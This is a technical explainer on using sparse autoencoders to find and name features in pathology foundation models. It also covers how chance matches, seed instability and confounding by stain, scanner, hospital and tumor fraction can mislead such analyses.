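A sparse autoencoder rewrites each representation as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active in any one tile. Researchers then try to name these features. The method needs no descriptors, so unlike a probe, it isn't limited to properties that someone thought to measure. A probe for nuclear area also uses all the columns of the representation at once, so it can succeed without isolating an individual feature to examine.

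### More properties than columns

PLUTO represents an image patch with 384 numbers, but tissue probably varies in more than 384 ways. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions by using a different direction for each property and letting the directions overlap. At most 384 directions can be exactly perpendicular in 384 dimensions, but thousands can be nearly perpendicular, because the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.05 in size. The overlap causes little interference as long as each patch shows only a few of the properties.

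A made-up representation with two columns and three properties shows the effect. Large nuclei add (1, 0), mucin adds (−0.5, 0.87) and surgical ink adds (−0.5, −0.87). The first column rises with large nuclei and falls with mucin and ink, so it has no single meaning. If a tile has only one or two of the properties, they can still be recovered by taking the dot product of the representation with each of the three directions and setting negative results to zero. A tile with only large nuclei gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. A tile with large nuclei and mucin gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both properties appear at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the representation is (0, 0).

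### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. Write z for the representation of a tile, with d numbers. The first layer, which is also called an encoder although it is separate from the image encoder, computes the feature activations

f = ReLU(W_enc(z − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the representation from them:

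ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the representation when it is active. The number of features is m = c · d, where c is the expansion factor. Training minimizes the average over all tiles of

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the activations and pushes most of them to zero. Engineers usually fix the length of the decoder columns at 1. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by halving every activation and doubling the length of the columns.

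The L1 penalty also distorts the activations that survive. If a single feature of true strength x accounts for a tile, minimizing (x − f)² + λf gives f = x − λ/2, so strong activations come out too low and those below λ/2 disappear. The top-k rule avoids this by keeping the k largest activations in each tile and setting the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_enc(z − b_dec) + b_enc).

The loss then needs no L1 term, but a tile of plain fat gets as many active features as one with tumor, vessels and immune cells. The BatchTopK variant keeps the k · B largest activations across a batch of B tiles, so complicated tiles can have more active features than simple ones.

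Expansion factors vary widely. *SCALE* (2026), a study that edits tissue images, turned 1,536 numbers into 12,288 features, a factor of 8. *CytoSAE* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used a factor of 64 for images of blood cells and got 49,152 features, more than half of which never became active.

### A plasma cell feature in PLUTO

*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) is a later version of the PLUTO study by Le, Shen and colleagues. They trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on 1.1 million patches, each 56 microns wide. With an expansion factor of 8, the autoencoder turned the 384 numbers into 3,072 features. About 20 percent of these were active in fewer than 0.1 percent of the images, and with a factor of 32 the share rose to 53 percent. In the constructed example, such a feature would be active in fewer than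 100 of the 100,000 tiles, and those few tiles might all come from one patient.

The researchers first looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly. Some features seemed to respond to mucin, red blood cells or poorly differentiated carcinoma, while others seemed to respond to blur, ink or the edge of the tissue. The researchers then ran software on slides from TCGA to count cells of five types in each patch, and searched for the feature that correlated best with each count.

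| Cell type | Strongest correlation with a sparse feature | Variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 | 49% |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 | 40% |
| Macrophages | 0.38 | 14% |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 | 4% |

The plasma cell feature, SAE-1736, is the strongest evidence for the method. Its correlation with each of the other four cell counts was below 0.1. The best of PLUTO's original columns reached only 0.29 for plasma cells and also correlated with other cell types. Unreliable counts could partly explain the low correlation for fibroblasts, but they are less likely to explain the low correlation for cancer cells, which software usually counts well. Cancer cells look very different from one tumor to the next, and the autoencoder may have learned a separate feature for each appearance.

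Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it responds to a single property. Le and colleagues measured this by dividing each of a feature's five correlations by their sum, ignoring signs, and computing the entropy of the resulting shares:

pᵢ = |rᵢ| / Σ|rⱼ|, S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The maximum entropy of 0.70 implies base-10 logarithms, so an entropy of S is equivalent to an even split among 10^S cell types. SAE-1736 had an entropy of 0.42, equivalent to 2.6 cell types, and the best original column had 0.65, equivalent to 4.5. The score doesn't measure how strong the correlations are, because dividing all five by ten leaves it unchanged. It also covers only five cell types, so a feature that correlated with plasma cells and blur would look as pure as one that correlated with plasma cells alone.

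Two further checks support the name. The sparse features of a similar network trained on ordinary photographs correlated only weakly with the cell counts. SAE-1736 also kept its specific correlation with plasma cells in melanomas and head and neck cancers from CPTAC. The published correlations cover only cell counts and colors, so they don't show whether PLUTO has a sparse feature for nuclear area. They also don't involve diagnosis or grade, whereas *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) studies named sparse features in prostate cancer grading.

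### What the most active tiles can hide

Pathologists usually find the top tiles of a sparse feature coherent. In a blinded study accompanying *Histoscope*, an open-source viewing tool, two pathologists judged features derived from UNI and considered 82 percent of the panels monosemantic. The tool labels a feature as monosemantic or polysemantic by how selectively it responds to one diagnostic class, which was a poor guide to the pathologists' judgments. They confirmed all 50 features labeled monosemantic, but also judged 32 of the 38 labeled polysemantic to be monosemantic. Most of those 32 followed a structure that occurs in several diagnoses, as large nuclei do.

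A feature can also be statistically useful but hard to name. Dasdelen and colleagues selected the 50 features that most favored each of two genetic subtypes of leukemia. Experts recognized 32 of the 50 features selected for one subtype as specific to it, but only 10 of the 50 selected for the other.

Correlating a feature with a descriptor makes its name more precise, but a low coefficient can mislead when the feature is sparse. Suppose a feature depends only on nuclear area but is active only in the 5 percent of tiles with the largest nuclei, where its activation rises in proportion to the amount by which area exceeds the cutoff. If area is normally distributed, the correlation is only 0.41, because activation is zero in the other 95 percent of tiles however much their nuclear area varies. A plot of average activation against nuclear area would show the cutoff.

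### Testing a name in both directions

The name "plasma cells" makes two predictions for new tiles. When the feature is active, plasma cells should be present, and when plasma cells are present, the feature should be active. The corresponding measures are

precision = tiles with both / tiles with the feature active

sensitivity = tiles with both / tiles with the property.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 25,000 tiles from 50 new patients contain plasma cells. The feature is active in 400 tiles, and 360 of these contain plasma cells. Its precision is 90 percent, which is high given that only 4 percent of all tiles contain plasma cells, but its sensitivity is 36 percent. A pathologist who looked at the 16 most active tiles would probably see plasma cells in every one, but would not see the 640 tiles that the feature missed. Researchers have to select tiles by the measured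 property, not by activation, to find those.

The sparsity penalty can cause such misses through what researchers call feature absorption. Suppose large nuclei and prominent nucleoli (dark spots inside the nucleus) have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a tile shows both at full strength. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, incur a penalty of 2λ. A combined feature that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined feature, and the feature for large nuclei may not activate in the tiles where the nuclei look most abnormal.

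Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often a language model's features have low sensitivity. A second language model wrote new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and they checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, so bad test texts are an unlikely explanation for the failures. Average sensitivity fell as the number of features increased. Tissue studies can run the same test more directly, because software has already measured the property in every tile.

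For a continuous property such as nuclear area, both measures require a cutoff for "large", which researchers should set before they see the activations. Le and colleagues grouped patches by the activation of the feature SAE-1736 and found that plasma cell counts rose steadily from the least active group to the most active. This tests whether high activation predicts a high plasma cell count. To test whether a high count also predicts high activation, researchers could group the patches by plasma cell count and plot the activation.

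### The best match among thousands

An autoencoder with thousands of features will contain one that matches almost any descriptor to some degree. If m features are independent noise, the probability that none of them exceeds a correlation of c is

(1 − p(c))ᵐ,

where p(c) is the p-value of a single correlation of size c. Setting this to one half gives the typical best match. For 3,072 features and 200 patients, it is 0.26 for any one descriptor.

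| Noise features | 50 patients | 200 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3,072 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 49,152 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Expanding 384 columns to 3,072 features raises the highest correlation expected by chance only from 0.22 to 0.26, whereas reducing the number of patients from 200 to 50 nearly doubles it. A feature chosen from 3,072 needs a correlation of about 0.30 over 200 patients to keep the risk of a false match at 5 percent. Chance matches also occur when researchers start from a feature and search for a name. With 50 independent descriptors to choose from, the best correlation for a feature that is pure noise is typically about 0.17.

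*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* compares 11 encoders of different sizes and accounts for chance matches. The researchers trained BatchTopK autoencoders on the encoders, with an average of 64 active features per patch. An expansion factor of 8 gave each encoder between 6,144 and 20,480 features, and an encoder with more features is more likely to match a cell identity by chance. The researchers therefore sorted each encoder's features into 3,000 groups with similar decoder directions. For each of 52 cell identities, such as plasma cells or mast cells, they searched for the group whose activity best followed the expression of its marker genes across the tissue.

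A high correlation is not enough to win, because immune cells of different types often sit together. Suppose a group correlates with plasma cells at 0.60, and the plasma cell and B cell maps correlate at 0.50. If the group followed plasma cells and otherwise contained only noise, it should correlate with B cells at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. A measured value of 0.45 exceeds that by 0.15 and counts as impurity. The score for a group g and an identity s is

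Q = r(g, s) − 3U,

where U is the square root of the average squared excess over all other identities, with negative excesses set to zero. Without the penalty, the 52 identities shared only 34 to 43 distinct groups, so some groups would have received several names. With it, there were 46 to 51.

The average score, balanced across cell lineages, was 0.30 to 0.37 for the pathology encoders and 0.21 to 0.23 for encoders trained on ordinary images. The number of features cannot explain this gap, because UNI scored 0.36 and DINOv2 scored 0.22 with 8,192 features each. Removing the grouping changed each encoder's score by at most 0.008.

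Grouping gives every encoder the same number of candidates, but picking the best of 3,000 groups can still inflate its correlation. The researchers chose and scored each group on the same patches, whereas they tested their linear probes on held-out sections. This may partly explain why Virchow's best group had a correlation of 0.71 with hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, while its probe reached only 0.29. But the selected groups in pathology encoders averaged only 0.02 to 0.04 for mast cells and three other identities, so searching 3,000 groups does not guarantee a high correlation. Choosing each group on some sections and reporting its correlation on others would remove the advantage from selection.

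In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained autoencoders for language models while holding either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for features from fully trained autoencoders. In a synthetic test with known features, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Good reconstruction and sensible-looking examples are therefore weak evidence that a feature is real.

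Results from medical images are mixed. For CT and MRI scans, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports monosemanticity scores of 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3 features and 0.04 to 0.20 for a baseline with random weights. But scores for BiomedParse, an encoder built for medical images, ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so some of its settings scored no higher than the baseline.

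### Features tied to the scanner

Sparse features can also reflect how a slide was prepared and scanned. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) looked for such features in small tissue samples from men with prostate cancer. The researchers had 8,141 aligned pairs of images, with one image in each pair from each of two acquisition protocols, ScanA and ScanB. They used an autoencoder to turn the 768 numbers from the encoder H0-mini into 3,840 features. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the protocol from these features and ranked the features by the classifier's weights.

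These weights are a filter in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, so a feature may have a large weight only because it helps cancel out tissue differences in another feature. A more direct measure is the difference in a feature's activation between the paired images of the same sample. Witte and colleagues mapped the features by these differences and found that the map agreed well with the weights.

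Many of these features responded to similar or identical tissue in both versions, so they seem to follow some tissue structure and also shift with the protocol. The label "scanner features" is therefore too simple. These features would fail a test that requires activity on only one protocol.

The researchers next zeroed the features most skewed toward ScanB and trained a classifier on ScanA to predict relapse within five years. The table lists the average AUC on test patients. The four other image sets came from different preparation and scanning conditions.

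| Input to the relapse classifier | ScanA and ScanB | Four other image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 sparse features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features masked | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features masked | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Masking 256 features barely changed the results. The improvement on the other image sets required masking 3,500 features, or 91 percent of the total, and it is unlikely that all of these were specific to a scanner. If the ranking ran from the weights most in favor of ScanB to those most in favor of ScanA, as the description suggests, the 340 remaining features were those that most strongly indicated ScanA. The classifier may have improved simply because it had fewer inputs and overfitted less. Masking 3,500 random features would test this, but the researchers did not report this control for AUC. They did compare against random masking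 when they measured which samples lie close together in the representation, and in that test the choice of features mattered.

Le and colleagues reported a more favorable result for PLUTO, whose five best cell-type features hardly differed between images from one scanner model and images from all others. The result covers only those five of 3,072 features, which were chosen because they correlated with cells.

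### A different seed gives different features

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which affect the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42 percent of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared.

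Even with nine seeds, about 35 percent of the features in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these had convincing descriptions, so a clearly named feature may still not appear again with a different seed. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than those with top-k, and smaller ones agreed more than larger ones. The PLUTO autoencoder is small and uses L1, so its features should be more reproducible. Le and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on different images and found a plasma cell feature whose activations correlated with those of SAE-1736 at 0.96. This strongly supports SAE-1736, but they give figures for only one other pair.

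Features for cell density and nuclear area may vary more from one trained autoencoder to another than a feature for plasma cells. Most tiles have no plasma cells, so a feature for them is naturally sparse, but every tile with cells has some density and some average nuclear size. Suppose the two properties are uncorrelated, have equal variance and are represented by perpendicular directions. One autoencoder might learn a feature for each property, while another might learn one feature for their sum and one for their difference. Ignoring the effect of ReLU, each feature in the second autoencoder would have a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with each property. If both properties are normally distributed, the two solutions satisfy the sparsity rule equally well.

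*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features had little individual effect, but they reflected recurring groups of directions that each autoencoder divided differently. This can also explain how benchmark results stay stable when features do not. In the BioScoring study, an encoder's score had a standard deviation of only 0.003 to 0.014 across five seeds, and a score can be that stable without the same features matching each time.

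If feature 812 of one autoencoder correlates with cell density at 0.60, it is a cell-density feature of that autoencoder. To attribute it to the encoder, researchers need to train several autoencoders, find the closest counterpart of feature 812 in each, and measure its correlation with density on new patients. If four out of five have a counterpart with a similar correlation, the feature probably reflects something in the representation. If only one does, but a linear probe predicts density equally well from all five sets of features, the representation contains density information and feature 812 is one of many ways to divide up that representation.

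## Ruling out stain, hospital and tissue composition

A learned feature can correlate with cell density in every autoencoder and in new patients, yet respond to something else. For example, a feature that responded only to gland outlines might correlate with cell density because both rise with tumor fraction, the share of the tissue that is tumor. Tumor fraction would then be a confounder, a third variable that affects both the feature and cell density.

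### How a third variable creates or hides a correlation

In the constructed example, whose numbers are all invented, tumor fraction correlates with feature 17 at 0.70 and with mean nuclear area at 0.60. If tumor fraction is the only link between the feature and nuclear area, the two will still correlate at 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42.

A confounder can also hide a real association. Suppose that dark staining raises feature 17, with a correlation of 0.60, and that darkly stained slides tend to come from patients with smaller nuclei, with a correlation of −0.50 between darkness and nuclear area. The stain alone would produce a correlation of −0.30 between the feature and nuclear area. If the observed correlation is zero, a positive association between the two must be offsetting the effect of the stain. Among slides of equal darkness, their correlation is 0.43.

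Tumor fraction is a likely confounder for most descriptors of nuclei. Tumor nuclei are usually larger than their neighbors, so average nuclear size rises with the amount of tumor. Encoder representations also vary strongly with tumor fraction. Ndubuisi correlated the main directions of variation among breast cancer representations with thousands of software measurements of the same slides. The highest of nearly 50,000 correlations, 0.65, was with the relative area of carcinoma. The mix of cell types can also confound the comparison, but measuring only tumor nuclei removes much of this effect without statistical adjustment.

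Stain, scanner and the choice between freezing tissue and fixing it in formalin affect both the encoder and the segmentation software. Freezing and fixing each leave their own artifacts. In Foroughi pour and colleagues' study, feature 983 followed cell density in breast cancer much more closely on frozen slides than on fixed ones, so a single figure for how closely it does so across all slides would depend on the proportion of each type.

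Besides these technical differences, hospitals also differ in their patients. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, compared the hospitals that contributed slides to TCGA and found that breast cancer patients differed significantly between hospitals in age, ancestry, receptor status and progression-free survival. A feature that correlates with a hospital's stain will therefore also correlate with many characteristics of its patients.

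### When pooling reverses a correlation

A correlation can be positive within each of two groups but negative when researchers pool the groups, which is called Simpson's paradox. The table gives an example with invented values for six patients. Hospital A stains darkly, which raises feature 17, and hospital B treats tumors with larger nuclei.

| Hospital | Mean nuclear area (square microns) | Feature 17 | Correlation |
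|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 8, 9, 10 | +1.00 |
| B | 60, 70, 80 | 2, 3, 4 | +1.00 |
| Both | all six values | all six values | −0.58 |

Within each hospital, patients with larger nuclei have higher values of the feature. The pooled correlation is negative because the hospital with larger nuclei has lower feature values overall. Subtracting each hospital's averages from its values before pooling restores the correlation of +1.00.

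Pooling hospitals can also create a correlation that is absent within each one. Suppose that two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients, and that one hospital's averages for feature 17 and nuclear area are both two within-hospital standard deviations higher than the other's. If the feature and nuclear area are uncorrelated within each hospital, the pooled correlation is still 0.50. Adding patients from the same two hospitals would make this misleading estimate more precise without correcting it.

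### Adjusting for tumor fraction

Tumor fraction is a continuous number, so it doesn't divide patients into natural groups. A partial correlation handles this by predicting both the feature and the descriptor from the confounder with a straight line, then correlating what the two lines fail to predict. For a feature x, a descriptor y and a confounder z, it equals

r(x, y | z) = (r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)).

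Suppose that feature 17 and mean nuclear area correlate at 0.50 over the 200 invented patients, and that their correlations with tumor fraction are again 0.70 and 0.60. The partial correlation is

(0.50 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14.

Nuclear area explained 25 percent of the feature's variance before adjusting for tumor fraction and 2 percent of the remaining variance afterward. With 200 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.27, so the feature may have a modest association with nuclear area independent of tumor fraction, or practically none.

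Ndubuisi applied this kind of adjustment to real data, using ranks instead of raw values. Scanner resolution correlated at about 0.58 with each of the two main directions of variation in the representations. After adjusting for resolution, 6,845 of the 14,610 significant associations (46.9 percent) remained significant, and another 684 became significant. The average strength of association fell by 32 percent.

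Ndubuisi concludes that resolution had confounded about half of the original associations. That slightly overstates the result, because an association can drop below the significance threshold without dropping to zero. If resolution differs between hospitals, adjusting for it could also remove some real differences between their patients. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust unadjusted correlations from collections like TCGA.

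### What adjustment cannot repair

Researchers can adjust only for factors they have data on. For the analysis above, Ndubuisi had no matched data on the contributing hospital, tumor purity or staining batch. Ndubuisi describes the associations that remained as adjusted for resolution rather than free of scanner effects.

Adjusting for a poorly measured confounder removes only part of its influence. Suppose the software measures tumor fraction in the constructed example with a reliability of 0.84. The true correlations with tumor fraction are then 0.70/√0.84 = 0.76 for the feature and 0.60/√0.84 = 0.65 for nuclear area. Their product is 0.50, so tumor fraction accounts for the whole observed correlation, and the partial correlation of 0.14 is an artifact of measurement error. A reliability of 0.84 would be quite good for such software. If it were lower, the corrected partial correlation would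 be negative.

The straight-line adjustment also removes only part of a confounder's effect if the true relationship is curved. No formula can correct for groups that do not overlap. If every patient with large nuclei came from hospital B and every patient with small nuclei from hospital A, the data would contain no patients with similar nuclei from different hospitals to compare.

Adjusting for a consequence of the property causes the opposite error. Pathologists assign grades partly by nuclear size, so a researcher who adjusts for grade removes some of the association under study. If feature 17 correlates with nuclear area at 0.50, grade correlates with area at 0.80, and the feature is related to grade only through area, adjusting for grade would reduce the real correlation from 0.50 to 0.33. Adjusting for tumor fraction can cause the same error. If the software identifies tumor cells partly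 by their large nuclei, the measured tumor fraction depends on nuclear area, and the figure of 0.14 may be too low. Researchers cannot determine the direction of influence from the correlations alone, so they have to know how the software produced the measurement.

The classifier's own score is another poor choice for adjustment. Suppose the score is the sum of feature 17 and feature 40, which are unrelated. Among tiles with the same score, a higher value of one feature requires a lower value of the other, so their partial correlation is −1. If feature 40 increases with nuclear area, feature 17 will appear to fall as nuclei get larger.

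### Composition and cell counts against an embedding

Researchers can test whether a confounder alone predicts the outcome as well as the representation does, instead of adjusting a correlation. Ndubuisi does this in the main benchmark of a single-author preprint from August 2026. The benchmark covers 285 TCGA breast cancer patients with both slides and gene expression data, and 11 frozen encoders, two of which are small projections of a general-image encoder.

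Ndubuisi used ridge regression to predict the activity of four gene programs, or sets of related genes, from each patient's average representation. The programs, fixed before any model was fitted, represent hormone-driven (ER/luminal) tumors, cell proliferation, the aggressive basal subtype and immune activity. Each patient's score for a program was the average scaled activity of its genes. Ndubuisi divided the patients into five folds and used only the training folds for all preprocessing and to choose the penalty.

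The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.56, and the encoder UNI2 performed best on all four programs. Shuffling the patients' scores 10,000 times gave correlations with a mean of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the results. The mean is slightly negative because the predictions for each fold come from the other folds, which have a slightly low mean score when that fold's scores are unusually high.

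Tissue composition and technical differences were still possible explanations, so Ndubuisi fitted three alternative predictors on 284 of the patients, using the same folds. The first used only the relative areas of seven tissue compartments, such as carcinoma, stroma and necrosis. The second used technical data, including scanner resolution and focus quality, and the third used 54 cell-count features.

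| Gene program | Tissue composition | Technical data | 54 cell-count features | UNI2 embedding | Embedding plus composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER/luminal | 0.207 | −0.056 | 0.438 | 0.487 | 0.481 |
| Proliferation | 0.229 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Basal | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0.443 | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| Immune | 0.082 | −0.003 | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.562 |

For three of the programs, the embedding was far better than tissue composition. For the basal program, it was ahead by only 0.024 (p = 0.77). These data are less decisive than Ndubuisi's claim that composition fully explains the basal result. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.08 for the difference, so the embedding's true advantage could be as large as 0.18. A safer conclusion is that the study found no evidence of an advantage. Another reason for caution is that technical data predicted the basal program better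 than any other.

The cell-count features scored 0.043 to 0.085 below the embedding on every program, in a comparison that favored the embedding because Ndubuisi chose UNI2 for having the highest scores on these same patients. On the immune program, the cell counts scored higher than eight of the 11 encoders had in the main benchmark. An earlier version of the comparison used the encoder CONCH for that program, and the counts appeared to score higher, at 0.518 to 0.470. Earlier work also found simple measurements competitive. Diao and colleagues predicted molecular traits from their 607 descriptors with AUCs between 0.601 and 0.864, which they considered comparable to "black-box" models.

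Nearly equal scores do not show that the embedding's predictions depend on cell counts. Two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons and make their errors on different patients. If one set of predictions correlates with the immune score at 0.518 and another at 0.561, the two sets can correlate with each other at anything from −0.42 to nearly 1. Comparing the predictions patient by patient would show how closely they agree. Even close agreement would not show whether the encoder responds to the number of lymphocytes or to something that accompanies them, such as dark, fine-grained texture.

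Combining the two predictors is more informative. If the basal predictions from composition and from the embedding were unrelated, the best combination would reach a correlation of about 0.68. The combined model reached 0.497, and Ndubuisi infers that the embedding already contains the information about composition. This is plausible, but the seven composition values shared a ridge penalty with 1,536 embedding values, which could have kept their weights too small to matter. A regression with only the two predictions as inputs would be a fairer test. The table does not include a model that combines the embedding with the cell counts.

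Shahid and AlGhamdi did find gains from adding measured descriptors to an encoder's features. With CTransPath, the AUC for distinguishing two types of lung cancer rose from 0.714 to 0.797. However, they report selected configurations, and their nine groups of descriptors allow 511 combinations. The lung images come from only 45 patients, so some of the gain may be due to the selection.

### How strongly encoders carry the hospital

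Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to TCGA. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancer types. A network that received clinical data instead of images averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients cannot explain most of this accuracy. Stain normalization, which recolors images to match a reference, lowered the AUC, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method tried.

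One reason may be that normalization changes color but does little to texture. Haralick texture features still varied considerably between hospitals after normalization. Measured descriptors can therefore reflect the hospital too, and a texture descriptor could correlate with a learned feature across hospitals only because both depend on how each laboratory prepares its slides.

Features from reused encoders can also identify the institution a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* examined 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on ordinary photographs identified the institution with 70 percent accuracy, and accuracy exceeded 86 percent with features from the same kind of network trained on tissue.

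Foundation models still have this problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 tiles from five hospitals and five types of cancer. Linear classifiers identified the hospital with 93 to 99 percent accuracy and the cancer type with 69 to 83 percent. De Jong et al. do not mention keeping the ten tiles from each slide in the same fold, so both results may partly reflect recognition of individual slides.

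de Jong and colleagues also looked at the 50 nearest neighbors of each tile in the representation. Their robustness index is the number of neighbors with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same hospital. Only Virchow2, at 1.2, scored above 1. When a tile's neighbors led to the wrong cancer type with Phikon-v2, the closest of the misleading neighbors came from the tile's own hospital more than 95 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

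Later work redefined the index as a share between 0 and 1, so its values are not comparable with that ratio. The new version counts only neighbors with the same tissue class from another hospital and neighbors with another class from the same hospital. Grisi and colleagues found that on Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides, this excluded between 54 and 90 percent of the tiles, depending on the encoder. The index used only the 11 nearest neighbors, but the first neighbor of either kind typically appeared around rank 149.

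Their alternative scores every tile by comparing its average distance to the five nearest tiles of each kind, however far away those are. If the tiles from its own hospital are at least as close on average as the other kind, the hospital dominates the tile's position. The table combines their Camelyon results with the accuracies that de Jong and colleagues measured on TCGA.

| Encoder | Cancer type identified (TCGA) | Hospital identified (TCGA) | Hospital identified (Camelyon) | Tiles dominated by hospital (Camelyon) |
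|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| H-optimus-0 | 76.7% | 94.8% | 96.5% | 31.5% |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 71.1% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 47.0% |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 99.9% | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 93.2% |

The hospital is easy to identify from all six encoders, but the encoders differ greatly in how much the hospital influences which tiles lie close together. All 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested had some tiles dominated by the hospital. A researcher who uses Virchow2 still cannot assume that feature 17 is independent of the hospital.

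Rescanning the same slides isolates the scanner's contribution, because the tissue and stain stay the same. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. Hou and Huang (2026) used these images in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* to learn to predict the shift between scanners. Their correction reduced the average distance between two representations of the same tissue by 16 to 39 percent, so most of the difference remained. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also reports scanner bias in several encoders on repeated scans of the same specimens. The paired images in *EXPOSE* allow a similar comparison for individual sparse features.

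Fine-tuning the encoder has worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* (2026) used matching tiles from tissue that had gone through 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Training pulled the representations of matching tiles together and pushed those of other tiles apart. The researchers measured the newer robustness index on PathoROB, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes as a benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. The index rose from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2, and most of the seven encoders ended near 0.9. The researchers also used this index to decide when to stop training, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Even when the index is high, it may still be possible to identify the hospital from the representations.

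Removing all information about the hospital from a representation may be undesirable. De Jong and colleagues argue that the directions for hospital and biology are probably not perpendicular, because hospitals treat different patients. If so, deleting everything that predicts the hospital would also delete some biology.

How researchers assemble their data can matter more than which encoder they choose. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, trained tumor classifiers on lymph node tiles from two Dutch hospitals. Classifiers built on existing encoders did well when each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumor and normal training tiles. When all normal training tiles came from one hospital and all tumor tiles from the other, and the test set reversed this, their AUC fell to nearly zero, meaning they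 ranked almost every tumor tile below almost every normal one. Stain normalization helped only partly. The team's own model, which first has a language model describe the tissue in words, kept its accuracy on these slides, but it too lost accuracy on lung cancer slides as the link between hospital and tissue class grew stronger.

### An order for the checks

Stratification should come first because it requires no assumption about the shape of a relationship and exposes reversals like the one between hospitals A and B. Researchers would compute feature 17's correlation with nuclear area separately for each hospital, for frozen and fixed tissue, and for slides with low, medium and high tumor fraction. In TCGA, each site code stands for one institution and one cancer type (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*). A study that pools several cancers therefore has to group the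 codes by institution before it can separate hospital effects from cancer effects.

With 200 patients, dividing the data by every confounder would leave groups of two or three. Researchers can instead divide only by the most important confounder, usually the hospital, and adjust for tumor fraction and stain within each hospital's group. They should choose these variables before they see the results. Otherwise, they could keep trying adjustments until they get the correlation they want.

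Comparing rival predictors helps interpret the adjusted figure. In the constructed example, nuclear area alone explains 25 percent of the variance in feature 17, tumor fraction alone explains 49 percent, and both together explain 50 percent. "Tumor fraction" is therefore a much better name for it than "nuclear size", although the feature's correlation of 0.50 with nuclear area looked respectable by itself.

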